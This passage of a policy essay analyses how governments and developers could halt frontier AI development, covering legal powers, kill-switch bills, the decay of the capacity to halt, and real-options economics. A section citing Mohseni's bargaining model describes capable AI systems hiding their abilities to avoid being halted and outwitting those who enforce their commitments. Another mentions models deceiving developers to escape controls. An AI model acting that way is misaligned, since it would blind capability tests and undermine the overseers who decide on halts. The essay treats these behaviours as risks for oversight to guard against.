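| European Union | AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model |
| South Korea | Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60(3) | The head of any central government agency | Require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
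| South Korea | Framework Act on AI, Article 40(3) | The Minister of Science and ICT | End a breach of safety duties, after an investigation |
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | The responsible state agencies | Suspend or recall a system after a serious incident |
| China | Generative AI Interim Measures (2023), Article 21 | The relevant regulators | Suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a breach or the case is serious |
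| China | Human-like Interactive AI Measures (2026), Article 30 | The relevant regulators | Suspend a service, or stop it if the provider refuses to correct a breach |

The seventh is California's AI Transparency Act, which requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made.

According to Perez, none of these powers lets an authority stop the training of a new model inside a company. They apply to services, systems in use and models on the market. The Commission's power comes closest, because it applies to the underlying model. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain, Canada and India had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

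The United States has no federal law written to let officials stop an AI system. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models and expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report when a model deceives them to escape their controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk, but these laws do not give the officials who receive the reports any power to interrupt the model.

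Bills in Congress would go further. In July 2026 two members of the House proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let homeland security officials order companies to shut models down in a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, explains this as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. The measures the bill lists apply to models that are already running. California's S.B. 1047, a 2024 bill, would also have required developers to be able to shut down a training run, but the governor vetoed it.

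Perez identifies six places where someone could stop an AI agent: the model, its links to other software, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. No law in force covers the servers, chips or power supply, which matter most for stopping a training run. He proposes an emergency power over the companies that control such infrastructure. Engineers have also proposed chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their authorization. The chips would then halt by default if renewals stopped, even if the cause was an administrative lapse at the agency.

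For now, developers mostly judge for themselves when to stop. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued. OpenAI itself had set the threshold, run the tests and decided how much to pause.

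### Courts and early warnings

US courts are poorly suited to ordering a halt on uncertain evidence. The Supreme Court has held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies before a full trial. In the price example, a warning meant a 36 percent chance of danger, and halting was clearly worthwhile because the loss would be so large. A judge who required the harm to be more likely than not would still refuse to order that halt.

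Judges can also block a halt that a government has ordered. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the order with an injunction, partly because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department issued a second order to the same effect, and an appeals court later ruled that this had not violated the injunction. A general halt to frontier training would be open to the same objection, so a law that authorized one would need to state how much risk justifies a halt.

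Aviation offers a better model. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft immediately, without asking a court. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. But it acted two days after China and was the last major regulator to do so.

### A stop with borrowed powers

The US government has already stopped two AI models by using a law written for another purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A method of bypassing Anthropic's safeguards had prompted the order. Anthropic trained a filter to block that method, then restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

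The order took effect quickly because Anthropic obeyed, but its legal basis was less secure. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the government's authority plausible and the facts murky. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether export law covers access to a model that stays on American servers. War on the Rocks reported that an Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, and noted that there was no trusted process for judging whether the danger was real. Officials had not disclosed a specific national-security finding, and Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and that other public models had similar abilities.

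The episode also illustrates the main objections to an off switch, one of which is the harm a halt can do. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order hurt people who were using the models to defend computer networks. The losses can also outlast the halt. Perez cites estimates that the drilling moratorium eliminated about 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast and cut deepwater permits by about 71 percent, though the spill itself may account for some of both declines.

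A more serious objection is that a government with a vague power to stop AI could abuse it to punish a company. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not drop contract terms that barred domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the two sides were still in court when the June order arrived. This does not prove that the order was retaliation. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* described the export-control power as the "least answerable instrument" the government had.

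Barnett and Scher reply that an off switch shared by many countries, with the same duties for all, would be hard to hijack. They still rate the risk of harmful political lock-in under their plan as medium. Their reply also barely applies to a first version that covers only the United States, because one government would control the switch alone.

### Keeping a temporary halt temporary

A halt without conditions for ending it could become permanent. Perez proposes that each emergency order give reasons, state what would allow the activity to resume, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for quick appeals but sets no time limit and no conditions for restarting.

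A long halt is less likely to last if it must be renewed often. Suppose an order lasts sixty days, the limit for some emergency orders under the US Clean Air Act, and each renewal has a 95 percent chance of passing. A five-year halt would need about 30 renewals and would have a 21 percent chance of lasting. With yearly renewals, the chance would be about 81 percent. Short orders therefore suit an emergency, but a moratorium as long as MIRI wants would need a different safeguard.

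A halt could instead end when someone proves that the danger is gone. The 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months, with no date set for its return, until regulators approved a software change and new training. That worked because engineers could find the fault and test the repair. If researchers cannot agree on what would prove an AI system safe, the same rule could keep a halt in place indefinitely.

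### How the ability to stop decays

The ability to halt AI development can weaken even if the law stays the same. If neglect lowered each of the five parts' chance of working from 90 to 80 percent, the chance that a halt works would fall from 59 to 33 percent.

Staff are the easiest part to lose, because the people who can judge a frontier model are also the people AI companies most want to hire. Suppose an agency has 20 such experts, loses a fifth of them every year, and has no budget to replace them. After three years it has about 10, and they depend more on what developers tell them. Perez writes that regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to evaluate models, and that almost all the evidence the law relies on comes from the companies.

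Legal powers that nobody uses can remain theoretical. South Korea's emergency shutdown provision dates from 2020, but its newer AI law, in force since January 2026, still funds research into how such a shutdown might work. Procedures can also fall behind technology. British railway crews once protected a stalled train by walking back along the line and laying small explosive charges to warn the next driver. As trains became faster, crews had to walk too far for this to work, and railways replaced the charges with telephones, radios and electrical signals. A plan for halting AI could become outdated much sooner if companies move training to new sites or spread it across many.

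Organizations also forget lessons from past emergencies. In 2013 passengers on a smoke-filled London Underground train pulled the alarm, saw little response, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. In 2023 about a hundred passengers escaped from another train in similar circumstances. Investigators thought a failure to apply the lessons of the first incident might have contributed to the second.

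A transit system in Boston offers a small example of recovery. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. In July, after a campaign reminded riders to use the buttons, the same escalator trapped someone else and was stopped in about two minutes. The button was available both times, but people used it much sooner the second time. Two accidents are weak evidence, and publicity about the death may have helped as much as the campaign.

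Of the ways to lose the ability to halt AI, dependence on it may be the hardest to reverse. A hospital or bank that cannot work without AI will resist an order to shut the AI down, and an agency that relies on AI to analyse threats may be unable to judge whether to give that order. Perez recommends that essential services remain able to operate at a minimum level without AI, and that the agency keep a plan it can carry out without the systems it may have to stop.

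### Making commitments while people have leverage

As AI systems come to depend less on people, the people may also lose the power to enforce a halt against them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats people and AI as two parties bargaining over resources. People have leverage while the AI needs what they supply, such as labour and chips, or while they can impose large costs on it. An AI that does not care about people will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before AI only if

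*x* < *s* + *c*.

In this simplified notation, *x* is the share of resources people need to be as well off as before AI, *s* is the share of the AI's output that depends on people, and *c* is the loss people can impose on the AI, as a share of its full output.

Suppose people need 20 percent of resources. If the AI depends on them for 30 percent of its output and they can impose a further loss of 10 percent, their leverage is 40 percent, which can be enough to secure that share. If both figures fall to 5 percent, their leverage is 10 percent, which is too little. The ability to shut AI down is one way to impose a loss, but it gives people less and less leverage unless it grows with what AI can produce.

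Mohseni then considers two periods, with people able to halt the move to more capable and independent AI after the first. If they expect a worse deal later, they will halt, even when some other deal would have made both sides better off. A binding promise from the AI about the later deal would prevent this loss. But the promise has to bind an AI that may learn to outwit whoever enforces it, and its terms reflect each side's bargaining power when they make it. Mohseni concludes that commitments are most likely to work if people secure them while they still have leverage.

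This supports an early start on building the means to halt AI, but does not show how early. Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will need people less, and most of his results treat all AI systems as a single party with its own goals. He also finds that only those who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere have this leverage. If a small group controls the chips, everyone else depends on how that group treats them, which raises the abuse-of-power objection again.

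If people halt any AI they know to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its abilities, even if its goals match theirs. In Mohseni's model, all highly capable systems hide their abilities when doing so has little downside and such systems are not too common. The staff who judge warnings then learn nothing from capability tests. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. He also recommends monitors from outside the group of AI systems they watch, because monitoring by AI gets weaker as misaligned systems spread among the monitors.

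## Where the formal models stop applying

Economists developed option models for shares, oil fields and factories, where the decision-maker can usually take prices from a market, has some idea of the odds and can lose only a limited amount. The same party also holds the option, pays for it and gets the benefit. None of these conditions fully holds for an option to halt AI development.

### No asset to price the option against

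The price of a financial option need not depend on anyone's opinion of the odds. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $150 or $50 next year, and interest is zero. An option to buy the share next year for $100 will then pay either $50 or nothing. An investor can get the same payoffs by buying half a share with $25 of her own money and $25 she borrows. The option must therefore cost $25 too, because at any other price traders could make a riskless profit by buying the cheaper of the two and selling the other.

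This method can value an oil field because the price of oil moves with the value of the field, but no traded asset moves with the value of a halt. Shares in AI companies reflect expected profits, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people other than the shareholders. Nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that paid out after human extinction.

*Real Options Analysis and the Assumptions of Corporate Finance* rejects the common objection that real options analysis fails when no one trades the underlying asset. It argues that the method is justified whenever investors want managers to maximize net present value. That argument may justify using the method for a company's factory, but it doesn't apply to a government trying to avoid a catastrophe, because the government isn't acting for investors.

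The government can use decision analysis instead, an approach that *Valuing Oil Properties* traces to the 1960s. The decision-maker assigns her own probabilities to uncertain events and works backwards from the later choices, as Traeger's planner did. She allows for risk through the discount rate or a formula for her own preferences. The price formula for the ability to stop is a small example. The resulting price depends on the decision-maker's beliefs, so someone with other beliefs has no reason to accept it.

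The discount rate also becomes a matter of judgment. Companies usually add a premium for risk, because most projects pay least in bad times. An ability to halt is closer to insurance, since it helps most when people would otherwise lose the most, and this may justify a rate below the safe rate. If the safe rate is 3 percent, a benefit of $100 in ten years is worth $74 today. Adding four percentage points for risk lowers that to $51, while subtracting two raises it to $91.

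Official guidance does not settle the discount rate. In the US government's instructions for analysing regulations, the default rate was 7 percent in 2003 and 1.7 percent in a 2023 draft. Cordes (2026), who compares the two versions in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, suggested about 3 percent, with alternatives from 2 to 4 or 5 percent.

### When nobody agrees on the odds

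Estimates of the chance of doom differ enormously, as Growiec and Prettner's list showed. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves "ambiguity" or "Knightian uncertainty", after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2007) adds ambiguity to the standard investment model. The firm in the model does not know how fast a project's income will grow on average. It considers a range of growth rates and judges every plan by the worst of them.

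The effect is easy to see in the earlier factory, which costs $100 to build and would now earn $4 a year, with interest at 4 percent:

| What the firm faces | Value of the option to build | Yearly income at which to build |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of 20%, average growth known to be zero | $25 | $8.00 |
| Volatility of 40%, average growth known to be zero | $45 | $14.90 |
| Volatility of 20%, average growth anywhere from −2% to 2% | $5.50 | $9.50 |

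Extra risk makes the option more valuable, because the firm gains from the good outcomes and doesn't have to build after the bad ones. But ambiguity makes it less valuable, because a firm that plans for the worst growth rate expects its income to shrink. Both lead the firm to wait for a higher income before it builds.

How uncertainty affects the value of an option to halt AI development depends on what people are unsure about. In one case, the values come from the price formula and the stopping probability *q* is 0.5, but the chance of danger *p* could be anywhere from 1 to 20 percent. A government that plans for the worst and cannot prevent development will assume 20 percent and value the ability to stop at 4.6, compared with 2.05 at the earlier 10 percent. If it could refuse development, it would do so, and the value of the ability to stop would fall from 1.05 to zero.

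Doubt about the halt itself makes the ability to halt less valuable. If *p* is 10 percent but *q* could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, a cautious government that cannot prevent development assumes *q* is 0.2 and values the ability to halt at 0.82.

Planning for the worst case gives great influence to whoever holds the most extreme view. Extending the range of *p* to 95 percent would raise the price from 4.6 to about 24 for a government that cannot prevent development. Someone still has to decide which estimates belong in the range, and that decision is as open to dispute as the choice of a single probability would be.

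People who disagree about the probability *p* can sometimes still agree on which of two plans is better. The expected value of a fixed plan changes linearly with *p*, so a plan that beats another at both ends of the range also beats it everywhere in between.

### Losses without a limit

An expected value also requires the possible losses to have a finite average. Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that they might not in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, which presents his "dismal theorem".

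People have to estimate from limited data how widely future outcomes vary. Because that estimate is uncertain, extreme outcomes are more likely than a bell curve implies, and their probability falls only slowly as they get worse. Statisticians call this a fat tail.

The second concerns welfare, where the standard formula makes an extra dollar worth more without limit as people approach having nothing. If that value rises fast enough relative to the falling probability of such poverty, one guaranteed dollar in the future has infinite expected value today. A society that took the formula literally would give up almost everything it now has to secure a little for later.

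Analysts can avoid the infinity by putting a cap on the loss, but the cap may then determine the answer. Suppose a disaster costs at least 1 unit, and the analyst counts every loss above the cap as equal to the cap:

| Chance that the loss exceeds *x* | Average loss with a cap of 100 | Cap of 10,000 | Cap of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*x*² | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1/*x* | 5.6 | 10.2 | 14.8 |
| 1/√*x* | 19 | 199 | 1,999 |

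In the first row, the analyst can set the cap almost anywhere without changing the average loss much. In the last row, the average loss rises tenfold each time the cap rises a hundredfold. Weitzman warned that the result could depend mostly on judgments about the tail and the cap, which the data could not settle. He did not think people should literally pay an infinite amount.

William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. People with such preferences would pay almost any price to remove a tiny chance of ruin, and people do not behave like that.

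Nordhaus's reply is a convincing argument against an infinite price, but the price could still be very large. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. Including future generations would raise that figure, but there is no agreement on how many to include.

The earlier price calculation in effect capped the loss *L* at 100. If development will happen anyway, raising *L* to 1,000 increases the value of the ability to stop from 2.05 to about 25, and raising it to 10,000 increases it to about 250. A government that could refuse development would pay nothing at either of these higher losses, because with *q* at 0.5 it would start only if *L* were below 114. As *L* grows without limit, the price therefore also grows without limit if development will happen anyway, but stays at zero if the government can refuse it.

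The benefits may have no limit either, as in Jones's model with risk aversion of 1. If both the loss and the benefit are infinite, subtracting one from the other gives no answer, so an analyst has to cap both first.

### Whether a halt is a real option at all

Adner and Levinthal (2004) argued in *What Is Not a Real Option* that managers apply the term "real option" too widely. The advantage of an option comes from being able to abandon the project, which many organizations find hard. Investing in stages does not in itself create an option.

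The owner of a share option can wait and see, because the share has a published price that the owner's actions do not affect. A firm developing a new technology has to "act and see". Its own work changes the prospects, and no failed experiment can prove that the technology will never succeed. Managers can always ask for more time, or try another design or market. People at one technology firm spoke of a "death row" of projects that the firm had marked for termination but kept extending.

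In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) reads Adner and Levinthal as setting three tests for a real option: a credible right, a bounded downside and a meaningful later choice. A company's small trial of AI software can pass all three because, in Tewari's model, the company can abandon the trial and lose only what it spent on it. The case for treating a halt to frontier development as a real option is weaker.

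Developers can stop their own training runs, but none of the laws Perez surveyed lets a government stop them, and no group of states has agreed on a joint halt. The price formula can account for an unreliable right to halt by lowering *q*, if someone can estimate *q*. New laws and monitoring could also make the right more reliable.

**A bounded downside.** The buyer of a share option can lose only the purchase price. Spending on monitors and inspectors is also limited, although misuse of the power to halt could do further harm. But the losses from developing now and planning to halt if danger appears have no such limit, because the catastrophe may come before the halt. In the earlier example, half of all dangers arrived without warning. So even with the ability to halt, no one can count on abandoning development at a small, known loss.

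**A real later choice.** A developer that gets an alarming test result can nearly always propose another safeguard and another test. OpenAI did much the same with Astra when it tightened security and continued development. The new safeguards may have been adequate, but the case shows how reaching a threshold can start a negotiation over safeguards instead of halting development.

Adner and Levinthal propose fixing the project's scope, deadlines and grounds for abandonment at the start. Before a training run, a developer could do this by publishing which results would end the run and naming an outside judge. But rigid rules also end projects that only needed more work. Some critics treated this as a problem of implementation. In *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) replied that efficient abandonment involves a strategic choice about which discoveries to give up.

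They also proposed that firms that really use options should abandon projects earlier and more often than others. Frontier developers have so far made only short or partial stops, such as Anthropic's six-week delay. This is weak evidence that they don't really use options, because they may not yet have faced a danger that called for a longer or fuller stop.

### Different holders, payers and beneficiaries

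Adner and Levinthal distinguish "holding the option" from "being the option" within a firm. An executive with twenty projects can drop one without much regret, but the manager of that project may lose a career and so has reason to see promise in it for longer. A government with the power to halt AI development would be in the position of the executive, while the developer's staff and shareholders would be in that of the manager.

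Whether anyone uses the option to halt can depend on how the losses and benefits are divided. Suppose a company would bear 5 percent of the loss from dangerous AI and receive 30 percent of the benefit from safe AI. With the earlier values, a halt that always worked would spare the company an average loss of 0.25, but false alarms would deprive it of an average benefit of 0.27. The company would therefore do better to ignore the warnings, even if halting were free. For everyone together, the same halt would prevent an average loss of 5 and give up an average benefit of 0.9.

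Paying for the option raises a similar problem. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people. If the ability to stop is worth 2.05 to the world and the gains are spread evenly among people, the American share is less than 0.1. A US government that considered only its own citizens would not pay 0.2 for it, though the world would gain about ten times that amount. Sharing the cost between countries could solve this, but would require another agreement.

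A total also doesn't show who loses. Patients waiting for a new treatment might suffer much of the loss from a halt, while people with little to gain from AI would get the same protection. Cordes recommends reporting the total first and the distribution separately, rather than combining them in one weighted figure. For a halt, this would show a legislature whom it might have to compensate.

### What regulators do with option values

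US agencies follow Circular A-4 when they analyse the costs and benefits of major rules. It is issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews those analyses for the president. Its first version, OMB (2003), mentions real options. When waiting would reduce uncertainty and some costs are irreversible, agencies may count the lost option to delay as a cost of acting now. They must also consider how delay could harm health, safety and the environment.

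An April 2023 draft revision discussed real options at greater length. It recommended the method for some cases, particularly "where irreversibility is material to your analysis", and gave endangered species and exhaustible resources as examples. It also noted that delaying a rule could be especially damaging when the rule protects against irreversible harm. The draft therefore covered both sides of the problem that Pindyck described.

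OMB (2023) replaced the old Circular that November. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). The Trump administration rescinded it that same month. Cordes, writing in February 2026, describes a return to the 2003 text. US agencies may therefore use real options, but the Circular does not require them to estimate an option's value.

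The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* describes the use of real options analysis in regulation over the previous decade as sporadic. In 2015 a federal appeals court considered whether the Interior Department should have calculated the value of waiting before it offered offshore oil leases. The court accepted that waiting could have a real economic benefit but let the department discuss it in words, because methods for measuring it were not yet well established. Environmental appraisals also offer few firm figures. Fisher and Hanemann's $328 million estimate for the wild corn rested partly on invented inputs.

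Better guidance alone may not change this. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, points out that the analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of ordinary costs and benefits, and some contain no numerical estimate of benefits. She doesn't identify a single cause, but calls for more training, research and data. She also points to the statement in both versions of the Circular that "you cannot conduct a good regulatory analysis according to a formula".

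Another drawback of using the 2003 text for AI is that it tells agencies to focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. A headline estimate limited to domestic effects would leave out about 96 percent of the lives a successful halt might save.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University wants agencies to use real options analysis much more widely, mainly because rules are hard to undo. It cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that 67 percent of US regulations have never changed since agencies issued them. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since some of those rules may have stayed unchanged because they worked.

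The Center also cites the legal scholar Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, who argues that an agency may be right to choose the less predictable of two rules. If the rule turns out well, the public keeps the gain, and if it turns out badly, the agency can repeal it. Like Rinehart's case for waiting, this argument holds only when the harm can be reversed.

### Gibson and Tang on near-existential risk

Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis is not well suited to AI rules whose effects are very uncertain and that may be meant to prevent a near-existential disaster. They consider several alternatives, including break-even analysis, real options and the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify failing to guard against serious harm.

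In a break-even analysis, the analyst calculates how much a rule must reduce a risk to justify its cost, rather than estimating how much it would reduce the risk. Suppose a monitoring system costs $10 billion a year. At $10 million a life, it justifies its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of human extinction by about one in 8 million. Counting only American lives, the required reduction is about one in 340,000.

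Both figures are so small that almost any safety measure would pass, including a useless one if its supporters were persuasive. The calculation also leaves out the loss from halting something safe, which could be far larger than the cost of the monitors. Break-even analysis is more helpful when it includes that loss and compares several measures.

Gibson and Tang think policymakers should err on the side of caution, and they recommend treating regulation as an investment that a government can later delay, expand, revise or abandon. These recommendations can conflict because a strict early rule may be hard to reverse. They are easier to combine in a law that only builds the ability to halt. Even then, the government would need to have a real choice later, in Adner and Levinthal's sense. If it never reopens its rules, the options to revise and abandon them are worth very little.

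### Answers that need no agreed price

Some results from the price formula hold even when people disagree about most of its inputs. Acting on a warning is worthwhile if

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *d*/*f* × *L*/*B* > 1,

where *d* and *f* are the chances of a warning when AI is dangerous and when it is safe, and *B* is the benefit of safe AI. With the earlier values, the condition holds when *p* is above about 2 percent. For someone who thinks the loss would be a hundred times larger, it holds above about 0.02 percent. The two would name very different prices, but if both put *p* at 5 percent, they should both act on the warning. The stopping probability does not appear in the condition at all, as long as a failed attempt to halt costs nothing.

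Rankings can be just as robust. Suppose *d* and *q* are both 0.5, development will happen anyway, and a government has the money to raise only one of them to 0.6. Better detection adds 0.05 × *p* × *L*. A more reliable halt adds the same amount minus the cost of carrying out more false halts. So improving detection is better whatever the values of *p* and *L*. If *q* were only 0.2, raising it would usually be better, because detecting a danger achieves little when the halt will probably fail.

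A break-even value can also help assess the concern that governments would abuse the power to halt. Let *f* now include every halt of safe development that the holder would try to impose, whether from a false alarm or for political gain. If development would otherwise go ahead and *p* is 10 percent, the ability to stop is worth having as long as *f* is below about 56 percent. If *p* is 2 percent, the limit is about 10 percent. These limits include only the lost benefits of AI, and would be lower if they also included the damage a government could do by using the power to entrench itself.
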